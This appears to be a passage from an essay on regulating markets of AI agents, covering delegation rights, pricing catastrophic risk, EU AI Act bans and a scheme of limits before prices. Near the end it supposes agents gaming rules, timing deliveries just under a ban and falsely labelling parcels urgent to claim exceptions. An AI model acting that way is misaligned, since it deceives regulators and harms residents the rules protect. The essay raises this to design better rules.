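*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a conditional right for agents that operate their users' online accounts. A platform with full control can shut out useful agents, while full user control may leave other people bearing some of the risks. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent was certified to limit the data it uses and keep records for inspection. The right would not cover exposing other people's data outside the task, so Anna couldn't use it to have her agent sell Cleo's messages, though Cleo would still depend on a certifier she didn't choose.

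Prices are hardest to apply to a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose an experiment would earn $20 million but has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is one death, so the experiment would still be profitable after a charge based on the $9 million value of a statistical life. If the chance is really one in 100,000, the charge should be $90 million, and past experience may not show which estimate of the risk is right. Damages after a pandemic would be $9 trillion, which no company could pay. Even at the one-in-a-million risk, if laboratories ran a thousand such experiments a year, the chance of at least one pandemic within a century would be nearly 10%.

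Krier wants agents to put a price on most harms but concedes that they can't "price the non-negotiable". His examples include a simple method for making nuclear weapons or a devastating pathogen. Somebody who wants to release a pathogen doesn't want to bargain, so the state has to forbid the release. A ban is less suitable for research that carries a tiny risk and might prevent a pandemic. Such research should instead be subject to a limit on the total risk from all laboratories, since each could stay under its own limit while the total kept growing.

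### How law combines the two

The European Union's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, or to exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. They may not build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. This ban protects people who never used the company's service. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A worker can't waive this protection in return for a bonus, so it is inalienable in Calabresi and Melamed's terms.

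The act generally bans police from using live face recognition in public places, but allows exceptions such as searching for a missing person. For other high-risk uses, including hiring, it sets conditions instead of a ban, and it doesn't charge companies for the harm that remains.

A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that gained more than that from breaking the ban could treat the fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa did, so regulators also need the power to order it to stop.

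American law on sulphur dioxide combines limits and prices. From 1995, power companies could trade permits to emit the gas, but buying more permits did not excuse a plant from meeting local air-quality standards.

### Limits first, then prices

A town could apply the same idea to an agent market:

1. Decide which losses no payment can justify. Good candidates are severe and permanent losses, harm to people who can't consent, and risks that could kill very large numbers at once.
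2. Set limits that protect each person or place, so that a quiet street can't make up for an unbearable one. For catastrophes, limit the total risk as well.
3. Charge for the harm that remains below the limits, and compensate the victims where possible.
4. Make payment systems reject any deal that breaks a limit, whatever the principals offer.

Krier's own scheme allows for rights that a payment should not override. He describes an agent's loyalties as nested layers, with the law on the outside, the provider's rules inside it and the user's wishes at the centre. The user can adjust only what the outer layers leave open.

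On the ordinary street from earlier, a limit of five deliveries a night has no effect while the $4 tax keeps deliveries at four. If the town mistakenly set the tax at $1, agents would arrange 5.5 deliveries, and the limit would raise total welfare from $20.60 to $22.50. But if deliveries became so valuable that six were best, the limit would lower total welfare by $1.50 a night.

Perrier's version of the welfare theorem compares an outcome only with others that leave protected rights unchanged. A market outcome can therefore be efficient in this sense even if everyone would be better off with different rights, so its efficiency doesn't show that those rights are well chosen.

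People with influence may also choose the limits to suit themselves. Calabresi and Melamed warn that a town might ban water pollution, supposedly for its residents' own good, when the main effect would be to preserve a resort for the very rich and put local people out of work. Publishing who gains and who loses from each limit would make this harder to hide.

Agents will also look for ways to act right up to the limits of a rule. If the ban starts at eleven, they may send many vans at 10:59. If each street is allowed five deliveries, every street may end up with five. A charge that rises as the limit gets closer would discourage this.

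Exceptions are harder to handle. A town that bans night deliveries will probably want to allow urgent medicine, but then every courier's agent has a reason to label its parcel urgent. The town could require confirmation from a pharmacy and suspend couriers that make false claims. It would still have to decide which medicines are urgent enough to justify waking residents.
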